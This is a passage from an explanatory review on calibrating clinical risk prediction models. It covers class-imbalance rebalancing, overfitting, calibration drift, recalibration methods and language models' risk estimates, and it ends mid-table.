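van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the effect on 3,369 premenopausal women from the ovarian tumor studies that also produced ADNEX. About 20% had a malignant tumor. The researchers fitted logistic regressions with three predictors to 2,695 of the women, with and without rebalancing, and tested them on the other 674.

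The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version of the model. The calibration intercept was 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.50 and −1.32 with it. The formula gives −1.44, since 518 of the 2,695 women in the training data had a malignant tumor.

At a 50% threshold, the ordinary model found only 31% of the malignant tumors, while the rebalanced models found about 70% to 75%. The ordinary model did about as well when its threshold was lowered to 19%, the prevalence in the training data. This follows from the formula, because a prediction of 50% after balancing corresponds to a true risk equal to the prevalence.

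Doctors who trusted the rebalanced probabilities would treat too many women. A predicted risk of 30% from a balanced model corresponds to a true risk of about 9%. In the test data, the net benefit of the rebalanced models was negative at thresholds of 30% and above, so using them to decide whom to treat was worse than treating no one.

The researchers also simulated 24 scenarios with known risks. At a prevalence of 1%, the median intercept after rebalancing was −4.5 or lower; the formula gives −4.6. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it because it discards data. With 2,500 patients, a 1% prevalence and 24 predictors, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events, too few for ordinary regression to produce stable estimates.

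### Ten clinical datasets

Defenders of rebalancing could argue that flexible models need it more than a simple method like logistic regression does. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They asked the developers of several published models to retrain those models with random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE, each to a 1:1 ratio, and to change nothing else. The test data kept their original prevalence.

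The 15 models included logistic regressions, random forests (averages of many decision trees), boosted trees (decision trees built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it), an ordinary neural network and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. The table shows one model per dataset, before and after undersampling.

| Outcome | Prevalence | Model | AUC | Brier score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
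| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | Boosted trees | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
| Low blood sugar in the next week | 9.6% | Boosted trees | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.138 → 0.170 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| High ketones in type 1 diabetes | 21.6% | Logistic regression | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.144 → 0.216 | 0.99 → 0.74 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 34.9% | Logistic regression | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.158 → 0.168 | 0.98 → 0.91 |
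| Survival with sepsis | 92.6% | Boosted trees | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.067 → 0.226 | 1.19 → 1.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | Neural network | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.183 | 0.91 → 0.98 |
| Cardiovascular death | 3.2% | Logistic regression | 0.73 → 0.65 | 0.201 → 0.281 | 0.80 → 2.01 |
| Blocked coronary arteries | 11.1% | Logistic regression | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 | 1.02 → 0.90 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care | 1.8% | Random forest | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.016 → 0.118 | 0.11 → 0.56 |
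| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | Boosted trees | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.034 → 0.155 | 0.87 → 0.91 |

Across all 15 models, the median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Only one of the 45 retrained models, the random forest in the table, had a higher AUC than the original. The median Brier score rose by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. For undiagnosed diabetes, the undersampled model's Brier score was almost five times that of predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

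The abstract of the journal version, *Tipping the balance*, also reports a fall of up to 0.10 in the area under the precision-recall curve. That is probably a misprint, because the median fall in the individual results was 0.01 for oversampling and undersampling and 0.03 for SMOTE.

The next table compares the intercepts with those the formula predicts for a model that was well calibrated before balancing.

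| Outcome | Formula | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Low blood sugar in the next week | −2.24 | −0.12 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.88 |
| High ketones in type 1 diabetes | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Diabetes in Pima women | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Survival with sepsis | 2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
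| Self-reported diabetes | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Cardiovascular death | −3.41 | −3.30 | −3.29 | −3.66 | −3.18 |
| Blocked coronary arteries | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care | −3.97 | −2.73 | −2.68 | −3.66 | −2.72 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

After undersampling, nine of the ten intercepts are within about 0.3 of the formula's values. The exception is the intercept for low blood sugar in the next week. The original model for that outcome has a nearly ideal intercept and slope but a worse Brier score than a null model would have at a prevalence of 9.6%, so the true prevalence in the test data was probably higher, perhaps 25% to 30%. The sepsis intercepts are positive because that model appears to predict survival, the common outcome, which balancing makes look rarer.

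The model for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even on the original data, which is about what balancing would produce. Its developers may already have used class weights. If so, the "original" model is not a fair baseline, and the study understates the harm from balancing for this outcome.

Rebalancing does not always shift the predictions of flexible models by the full expected amount. For death within 48 hours, oversampling moved the calibration intercept only to −0.91 and SMOTE only to −0.36. This is probably because flexible trees can isolate the copied or artificial patients in small regions, which leaves the predictions for other patients almost unchanged.

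Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, found a similar exception in simulations. They combined four corrections with six learning methods in 18 scenarios. At a prevalence of 20%, every correction led to overestimated risks with every method, except random oversampling with a random forest. When they predicted death within 90 days for intensive care patients in Boston, every model that used a correction overestimated risk, including random forests with random oversampling. So did RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, two methods that undersample automatically.

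### The case for rebalancing

Rebalancing can help some learners rank cases more accurately. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. In it, SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. The benchmark did not include strong learners such as boosted trees.

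In tests by Intharah and colleagues with random forests and boosted trees, SMOTE did not significantly change the AUC. It improved the balance of sensitivity and specificity, but adjusting the threshold without resampling improved it more. Carriero and colleagues found that, at a prevalence of 2%, all the corrections slightly improved the ranking of support vector machines and random forests and worsened that of boosted trees. In their Boston data, the corrections improved ranking only for the support vector machine, and the best AUC came from a random forest without correction. Developers can therefore usually improve ranking by choosing a stronger learner.

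Developers can also rebalance and then correct the probabilities. Multiplying the odds by b reverses the shift, so the 74% prediction in the earlier example returns to 5%. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a stroke trial (*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*). The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than the uncorrected rebalanced models and had the same AUC. But the correction only brings developers roughly back to what they would have had without rebalancing, and undersampling discards data.

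The correction works less well after SMOTE. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied it to boosted trees on five datasets, most of them not medical. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.090 to 0.096, while a correction fitted to held-out data reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what patients with the event look like as well as how many there are. The intercepts in the table above suggest another cause. If resampling raises a model's odds by less than the full factor, dividing them by that factor overcorrects.

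Liu thinks SMOTE does little harm but undersampling does serious harm, mainly because it leaves so few cases. On a dataset with 34 events among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. To separate the causes, Liu trained a model on a balanced random sample of the same size, about 50 cases, and got an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was balanced too, so the test cannot show whether the small sample or the shifted event rate caused the error. Predicting 50% for everyone would give an ECE of 0.49 in these data, so the shift alone could account for the error.

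Many studies would not detect poor calibration caused by rebalancing. None of the 71 empirical studies that Intharah and colleagues examined reported a calibration measure. They also estimate that 37% of applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Copies of test patients, or artificial patients made from them, then appear in the training data and inflate the measured performance. The test data are also balanced, so a prediction of 74% for a patient with a true risk of 5% can look perfectly calibrated.

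### Why overfitting lowers the slope

Training can also make predictions too extreme without changing their average. When the training data contain few events, the model estimates each predictor's effect imprecisely. If diabetes happens to be unusually common among the patients who died, for example, the model exaggerates its effect. These errors add random variation to the predicted log-odds, which makes the predictions more spread out than the true risks.

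Suppose the true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's predictions add independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The predicted log-odds then have a variance of 1.25, and the calibration slope in new patients is about 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the average risk is near 50%, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of about 85%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 15%. Training on more events makes the errors smaller and brings the slope closer to 1.

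Rebalancing can make overfitting worse. Oversampling adds rows but no information, so a method that relaxes its limits on overfitting as the number of rows grows may relax them too much. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, gave calibration slopes below 1 even with a penalized regression designed to prevent overfitting. In the ten clinical datasets, SMOTE lowered the slope of the ordinary neural network from 0.91 to 0.62 and that of TabPFN from 0.96 to 0.48.

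### Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks

As a logistic regression gets more training data, its calibration slope in new patients from the same population approaches 1. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* that random forests behave differently.

Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random resample that contains about 63% of the patients. If the trees are fully grown, a tree predicts a risk close to 100% for a patient in its resample who died and close to 0% for one who survived. Suppose two patients each have a true risk of 20%, only one died, and the trees that weren't trained on them predict 20%. The forest gives the one who died about 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 20% = 70%, and the survivor about 7%. It therefore separates deaths from survivors almost perfectly in the training data, but its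 predictions there are too moderate, since every patient with a prediction of 70% died.

A random forest's peaks in predicted risk around individual training patients often do little harm to predictions for new patients, who were not used to build the trees. In data on 8,398 women with ovarian tumors, a random forest's score for distinguishing five types of tumor fell from 0.97 in training data to 0.56 in test data, while a regression scored 0.52 in both. The forest did worse than regression in test data on brain injuries (0.54 against 0.60) and strokes (0.35 against 0.41).

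In simulations with 192 scenarios, the random forests' median calibration slopes in new patients ranged from 0.45 to 2.34. More training data did not bring the slopes to 1, and those above 1 after training on 200 patients were even higher after training on 4,000. A slope of 1 therefore does not show that a forest has enough training data, though it still describes the spread of the forest's predictions.

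Barreñada and colleagues advise against using fully grown trees to estimate probabilities. When they tuned the forests for accurate probabilities, the best minimum number of patients at the end of a branch was 8 for the ovarian data, 261 for brain injuries and 591 for strokes. Common software defaults are much smaller.

The predictions of boosted trees tend to become too extreme as training continues, because each new tree pushes them closer to the training outcomes. When Liu increased the number of trees in a random forest from 5 to 300, the average ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.024. When Liu increased the number of boosting rounds from 10 to 500, the average ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.125. The datasets were small, which inflates the ECE, but that cannot explain why it fell for one method and rose for the other on the same data.

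Neural networks can fail in a similar way. Once a network ranks all its training patients correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by making every prediction more extreme. The comparisons here give little evidence of how much this matters for medical risk models. Among the 15 models, TabPFN, a pretrained network, had a slope of 0.96 without rebalancing. The ordinary neural network had a slope of 0.91, but its developers had survey data from 253,680 people and only 35 predictors. Networks with far more inputs and far fewer patients can overfit more easily.

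## Kidney injury and ICU readmission models: drift and recalibration

A model can also lose calibration after development, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change while the model's coefficients stay the same. Researchers call this calibration drift.

### Nine years of kidney injury predictions

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which some patients develop in hospital. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) trained seven models to predict it, including logistic regressions, a random forest and a neural network, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They then tested each model, unchanged, on admissions from the next nine years.

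The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) note that the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2% over the same period. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, its O:E ratio at the end would have been 0.81 and its calibration intercept about −0.23. A predicted risk of 10% would then have meant an actual risk of about 8%. The real error may have been larger, because the patients became older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer, changes that normally raise a model's predictions.

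The overestimation grew over time in the regressions but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. These two models also remained well calibrated over ranges of predicted risk that covered more of the admissions.

The falling event rate helps explain why all seven models overestimated risk, but not why the regressions did worse. Davis and colleagues link that difference to changes in how strongly the predictors were associated with kidney injury. Davis (2017) also points to case mix in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that adds models for death within 30 days of admission. Among the death models, changes in case mix affected the random forest, the neural network and one penalized regression less than the other regressions.

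Changes in case mix can cause drift, as the first section's example of 300 patients with a predicted risk of 20% suggests. Half of them had diabetes and a true risk of 30%, and the others had a true risk of 10%. If the share of patients with diabetes at this prediction rises to 70%, the group's event rate rises to 24%, although no patient's risk has changed. A model that gives patients with and without diabetes their correct risks avoids this error, and a flexible learner with national data probably comes closer to doing so than a simple regression.

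Drift was much larger for EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the O:E ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a downward trend. Improvements in anesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have lowered the death rate and led surgeons to accept sicker patients, which would raise the predictions.

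### Four models in daily use

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models that a large healthcare organization was already using. The study covered 18 to 24 months for each model, with no retraining or threshold changes.

| Model predicts | AUC before use | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
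| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four slopes fell, so the predictions became too extreme. For the first two models, the slope dropped by 0.13 in the first six months while the AUC fell by only 0.01, a change that could be due to chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem much later. The scan model is an exception, because its AUC fell by 0.03 in the first six months.

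Event rates hardly changed, so they can't explain the decline. Kopanitsa links it to recent vital signs, laboratory results and staff-entered parts of the record, which were increasingly missing or late when the models made their predictions. Periods with more missing data had lower slopes, while shifts in patient demographics had almost no association with the slope. These regressions use one observation per model per month, fewer than 100 in total, so they are weak evidence of a cause.

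The calibration intercepts fell too, to −0.36 for the intensive care model. The methods section does not specify whether the regression fixed the slope at 1. If it did, the model overestimated risk on average. If the regression estimated the intercept together with the slope of 0.71, a predicted risk of 9% corresponded to an actual risk of about 12%, so the model underestimated risk at that level.

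Drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. The AUCs were stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but decision curves showed no loss of clinical utility.

Poor calibration in later patients can have causes other than drift, such as overfitting. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a model with an AUC of 0.88 in 152 later patients, but a calibration intercept of −1.23 and slope of 0.58. The event rate was 51%, compared with 55% in the development data, and the predictors had not changed significantly, so overfitting is a more likely explanation than drift.

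### Detecting drift

The simplest way to monitor calibration is to compare observed and predicted events at regular intervals. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes calculating the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio every quarter and recalibrating when it has changed by 20%.

The rule is less reliable when a hospital has few events. If a hospital expects 100 events per quarter, chance alone moves the ratio by more than 20% in about 5% of quarters. If it expects 25, this happens in about a third of quarters. The rule can also miss real drift. The fall in kidney injury from 7.7% to 6.2% is a 19.5% change, just under the threshold, and a falling calibration slope may not change the ratio at all.

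*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) proposes a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a tool from industrial quality control, to show whether and when a model loses calibration. Such a chart adds up evidence case by case. In a common version for risk predictions, each patient contributes

W = ln( Rʸ / (1 − p + Rp) )

where p is the predicted risk, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and R is the change in odds that the hospital wants to detect. The total starts at 0 and never goes below it, and an alarm follows when it passes a set limit.

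With R = 0.5, the chart tests whether the true odds have fallen to half the predicted odds. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% adds 0.05 to the total if the event does not happen and subtracts 0.64 if it does. When the predictions are correct, the average contribution is slightly negative, so the total stays near 0. If the odds have halved, the average contribution is about +0.015, and the total passes a limit of 3 after about 200 patients on average. A lower limit would give earlier alarms but more false ones.

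*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes two other methods. One updates a calibration curve as outcomes arrive and, when the error passes a threshold, selects recent, stable data for recalibration. The other estimates calibration without outcomes, using summaries of the new patients' data such as their average predicted risk.

Monitoring a model without outcome data saves time. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days to arrive for the intensive care model and two to eight weeks for the outpatient model. But such monitoring can detect only changes that appear in the inputs. If a better treatment halves the death rate among the same kinds of patients, the inputs and predictions stay the same while the model's calibration gets worse.

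### A readmission model moved from Amsterdam to Leiden

When a model is moved to another hospital, the patients, treatments and records can all change at once. Pacmed Critical is a commercial tool that estimates the probability that a patient will return to intensive care or die unexpectedly within seven days of leaving it. Doctors can use it to decide when a patient is ready for an ordinary ward. Its developers trained boosted trees on records from a university hospital in Amsterdam.

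de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested the model at Leiden University Medical Center, where 577 of 10,052 admissions (5.7%) led to readmission or death. The two hospitals had patients of similar age and similar event rates. Even so, the AUC was 0.78 in Amsterdam and only 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.76) in Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019.

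Retraining the model on Leiden data from 2011 to 2015 raised the AUC to 0.79, and adding data from 2016 and 2017 did not raise it further. The retrained model also had new predictors, including the patient's specialty and more measures of severity, so the gain may not come from retraining alone.

Retraining did not fix the calibration. The models trained in Leiden had slopes below 1 and intercepts above 0, so their predictions were too extreme and, on average, too low. After the researchers applied isotonic regression, a flexible correction explained below, the original and retrained models had slopes between 0.95 and 1.02 and intercepts between −0.09 and 0.07. Fitting and testing the correction on the same patients would have given almost exactly 1 and 0, so the researchers probably used different patients for each. The estimates after correction are still imprecise, with an interval of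 0.72 to 1.28 for the original model's slope. The width of the intervals suggests that the test group had only about 100 events.

After recalibration, the two models differed mostly in how well they ranked patients. At a 5% threshold, the retrained model had a net benefit of 35 per 1,000 patients and the original about 30. At 10%, the figures were 15 and about 10. De Hond and colleagues describe the 35 as a reduction in the number of patients who are readmitted or die. That is too optimistic, because net benefit counts patients whom the model correctly identifies, and a longer stay in intensive care won't prevent every readmission.

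### A new intercept

Most methods of recalibration keep the model and adjust only its output. The simplest adds one number, a, to the logit of every predicted risk p to give a new risk p′:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

The analyst chooses *a* so that the new risks add up to the observed number of events. This corrects a shift in baseline odds and needs little data. When events are rare, the standard error of *a* is about one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events, *a* is accurate to within about 0.2, so the odds are accurate to within roughly 20%.

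A new intercept cannot correct predictions that are too extreme. In *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk*, Kobes, Terpstra and colleagues (2023) tested a model from Memphis, Tennessee, that predicts pneumonia in injured patients from eight facts available soon after arrival, such as injury severity. In 809 patients in Utrecht, the Netherlands, the AUC was 0.83. The average predicted risk was 6.4%, but 86 patients (10.6%) developed pneumonia. The calibration slope was about 0.6 (0.63 in the text and 0.609 in the figure), so the predictions were too extreme.

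The researchers corrected the average by adding 0.80 to every logit. (The paper gives 0.80 as the new intercept in place of −3.08, but that would put a typical patient's risk at almost 40%.) The slope was still 0.609 and the AUC still 0.83. Algebra shows why. If the true log-odds are c + b × logit(p), they can also be written as

(c − ba) + b × (a + logit(p))

so the slope b is the same for the old and new predictions. With a slope of 0.61, patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fourfold, and a new intercept does not change this. It can even make some predictions worse. The highest predicted risks were already too high, and adding 0.80 raises a prediction of 40% to 60%.

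The average prediction was off partly because the outcome had changed. The Memphis model predicted ventilator-associated pneumonia, while Kobes and colleagues counted all pneumonia that patients developed in hospital. Only 50 of the 809 patients (6.2%) had ventilator-associated pneumonia, close to the average prediction of 6.4%.

### Intercept and slope

Logistic recalibration uses the same regression that measures the calibration slope:

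logit(p′) = c + b × logit(p)

Logistic recalibration corrects predictions that are too high or too low, as well as those that are too extreme or too moderate. Platt scaling applies the same idea by fitting a logistic regression to a model's raw score, which need not be a probability. It was first used for support vector machines.

Logistic recalibration adjusts only an intercept and a slope, so it cannot correct a calibration curve with bends that those two numbers can't describe. It also keeps patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the average level of risk. In the COVID-19 example by Riley and colleagues, it took more than twice as many patients.

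### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, a popular method for neural networks, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T:

logit(p′) = logit(p) / T

Temperature scaling is logistic recalibration with b = 1/T and c = 0. A temperature above 1 moves every prediction toward 50%. The method is fairly stable in small samples because it has only one number to estimate, but it cannot shift the average prediction separately from the spread. This is a serious weakness when events are rare, because a temperature above 1 then raises nearly every patient's predicted risk.

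For example, Model B from the first section made predictions that were both too high and too extreme. Its slope of 0.76 means they should be more moderate, but the best-fitting temperature is 0.92, which makes them slightly more extreme. This happens because most patients have predictions below 50%, and temperature scaling can lower those only by moving them further from 50%.

| | 600 patients | 300 patients | 100 patients | Expected events |
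|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 5% | 20% | 60% | 150 |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 90% | 270 |
| New intercept | 3.5% | 18% | 75% | 150 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.5% | 39% | 92% | 260 |
| Intercept and slope | 5.5% | 18% | 62% | 150 |
| Isotonic regression | 5% | 20% | 60% | 150 |

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never decreases as the prediction increases. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk and starts with each patient's own outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average and repeats this until the values never decrease. Each patient's new risk is then the event frequency in a block of patients with similar predictions.

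Suppose ten patients, in order of predicted risk, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third patient had the event and the next two did not, so all three get their average, a risk of 33%. The sixth and seventh get 50% for the same reason. The first two patients get 0% and the last three get 100%, but ten patients are too few to justify such extreme predictions.

The method can correct any error that keeps patients in the right order, including curves that logistic recalibration can't fix. It gives a perfect result for model B because the example has only three large groups, already in the right order, with exactly the expected number of events in each. In real data, each block of patients needs enough events for a reliable estimate. If a block of 200 low-risk patients contains four events, its new risk is 2%, but the true risk could be from about 0.5% to 5%. Patients in the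 same block also get identical risks, which can slightly lower the AUC.

### Refitting the model

None of these methods can improve the ranking of patients whom the model puts in the wrong order. This requires refitting, which means estimating all the coefficients again from local data:

logit(p′) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the predictors. For boosted trees or a neural network, the equivalent is retraining.

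Refitting needs the most data because every coefficient has its own error. Kobes and colleagues had 86 patients with pneumonia when they refitted the pneumonia model. Emergency abdominal surgery multiplied the odds of pneumonia by 6.5 in the Memphis model and by 0.42 in the refitted one. The second figure would make surgery protective, but its confidence interval is wide (0.09 to 1.58) because only 26 patients had the operation. The researchers could not estimate a coefficient for penetrating injuries because none of the 23 patients with such injuries developed pneumonia.

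The refit improved the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.84 and the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.087. A null model would have a Brier score of 0.095, so the scaled Brier score rose from 0.06 to 0.08. Adding age helped more, raising the AUC to 0.87 and the scaled Brier score to about 0.18. All these results come from the patients used for the refit, so they probably overstate performance in new patients.

*A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* gives two reasons why full refitting is usually not the first choice. The new dataset is often small, which risks overfitting, and the old data go unused. Bayesian updating is a compromise that starts from the old coefficients and changes them only as far as the new data justify.

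### Choosing a repair

Before recalibrating a model, a hospital should look for the cause of the miscalibration. If laboratory results now arrive too late for the model to use, recalibrating would fit the model to the delay, and its predictions would be wrong again once someone fixed the delay. If the outcome has a new definition, as in Utrecht, the hospital has to decide which outcome it wants to predict.

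If the slope is close to 1, a new intercept is enough. For regression models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend updating the intercept first and refitting only when the sample is relatively large. The review *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* advises adjusting the intercept and slope before moving on to partial or full retraining. A poor AUC is the main reason to go straight to retraining, as in Leiden, but the new model may also need recalibrating.

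A closed test procedure uses significance tests to choose how much to update a model. It first tests whether a full refit fits the new data significantly better than the original model, and keeps the original if it does not. Otherwise, it compares the refit with a version that updates only the intercept, then with one that updates the intercept and slope. It selects the simplest version that the refit does not significantly beat, or the refit itself if it beats both. Small samples therefore tend to lead to small changes, which limits overfitting but can leave real errors uncorrected.

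Recalibration can overfit. An analyst with 30 events may estimate a calibration slope of 0.7 when the true slope is 1, and recalibrating with that estimate would make good predictions worse. The correction therefore needs testing on patients who were not used to fit it. The recalibrated ADNEX was not tested this way.

### How often to update

Updating can worsen the calibration of a model that has not drifted. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated this. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models had intercepts and slopes further from the ideal values than the unchanged model did. When the event rate rose or fell, the unchanged model's intercept moved further from 0 at each prediction time, and updating helped. Discrimination was about the same in every case.

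Drift in the veterans' hospitals was slow compared with chance variation. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over nine years, a shift of about 0.23 in log-odds, or 0.026 per year. An intercept estimated from 100 events has a standard error of about 0.1, which is almost four years of that drift. A hospital that re-estimated its intercept every quarter from 100 events would mostly be adjusting to random variation.

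Faster change justifies more frequent updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that update themselves using the latest 2,000 patients. A shorter window would follow changes in the disease and its treatment more closely but would contain fewer deaths. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration worked better than the other strategies it tested and depended least on the length of the window. It also advises considering the number of events available before choosing a strategy.

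Frequent retraining can also make a model worse, because the new data include patients whom doctors treated differently in response to the model. In a 2023 simulation with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, with sensitivity held at 90% (HealthDay, *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*).

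Davis and colleagues recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid drift, not only at fixed intervals such as once or twice a year. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study in which Davis's group did this for a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, a procedure that threads a thin tube into the heart. Over six years of monitoring, the group used a statistical test to choose each update, which resulted in one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated risk.

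## Language models asked for a patient's risk

Developing, testing and recalibrating a risk model takes local outcome data and people to analyze them, which many hospitals lack. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. They seem to offer a way around this lack because a doctor can give one a patient's record and ask for the risk of death without first training it on local patients.

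### Four ways to get a probability

- **Stated number.** The prompt asks for a probability and the model writes one, such as 0.20.
- **Token probability.** Before writing anything, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researcher asks a yes-or-no question and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- **Repeated answers.** The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and takes the share of "yes" answers.
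- **Trained classifier, or probe.** The researcher takes the numbers inside the network after it has processed the record and fits a regression that links them to known outcomes.

If s₁ and s₀ are the network's raw scores for "yes" and "no", the token probability is

p = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₀))

Fitting a logistic regression makes its average prediction match the prevalence in its training data, but the first three methods have no such step. A token probability measures how likely the word "yes" is to follow a particular prompt. A stated number may draw on death rates in medical papers, but those come from other hospitals.

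The share of repeated answers that are "yes" measures how consistent the model is, not the patient's risk. If a patient has a 10% risk of dying, the best answer to "Will this patient die?" is "no", so a model that always gave the best answer would have a share of 0%. The method also takes a lot of computation, since in *TRIAGE* (2026) it worked better than a single stated probability only with about 30 answers per question. Even with 30 answers, the estimate of a true share of 10% has a standard error of more than 5 percentage points.

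A probe learns from outcomes, so it can be well calibrated at the hospital where researchers fit it. But like any other regression, it can overfit or lose calibration at a new hospital.

### A 2026 model that ranks well and predicts twelve times too many deaths

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a small open model that runs on a laptop and gives token probabilities. They adapted it on clinical notes from the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases. The test patients came from the same hospital, which may have helped the model. For comparison, they trained boosted trees on up to 1,000 local patients per task.

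| Outcome | Prevalence | AUC, MedJev | AUC, boosted trees | ECE, MedJev | ECE, MedJev recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.286 | 0.007 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Stay longer than 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.719 | 0.191 | 0.027 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.147 | 0.041 |

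Without any labeled examples, MedJev ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital at least as well as the boosted trees did. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while 2.6% of the patients died, an O:E ratio of 0.08. The expected calibration error (ECE) equals the difference between those two percentages, 28.6 percentage points, so the model overestimated risk in every group of patients used to calculate the ECE.

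The same model was well calibrated on medical exam questions and published case vignettes, with an ECE between 0.028 and 0.063. When it gave its chosen answer a probability of 80%, the answer was right about 80% of the time. An exam question contains the facts needed to find the one correct option, but a patient's risk also depends on how often similar patients die in that hospital, which the patient's record does not include. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore little evidence of good calibration on patients.

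Qwen3.5-9B, the general model from which MedJev descends, had an AUC of 0.899 for death and an even larger ECE, 0.43.

### The wording of the question changes the risk

In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), Zhan, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, another small open model, the discharge summaries of cancer patients from the same Boston hospital. They asked it whether each patient would die within 90 days and used the token probability as the predicted risk. The test set had 5,666 records, and 16% of the patients died. The table counts a predicted risk of at least 50% as a prediction of death. All results are averages over 11 cancer types.

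| Prompt | AUC | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only, first wording | 0.828 | 69% |
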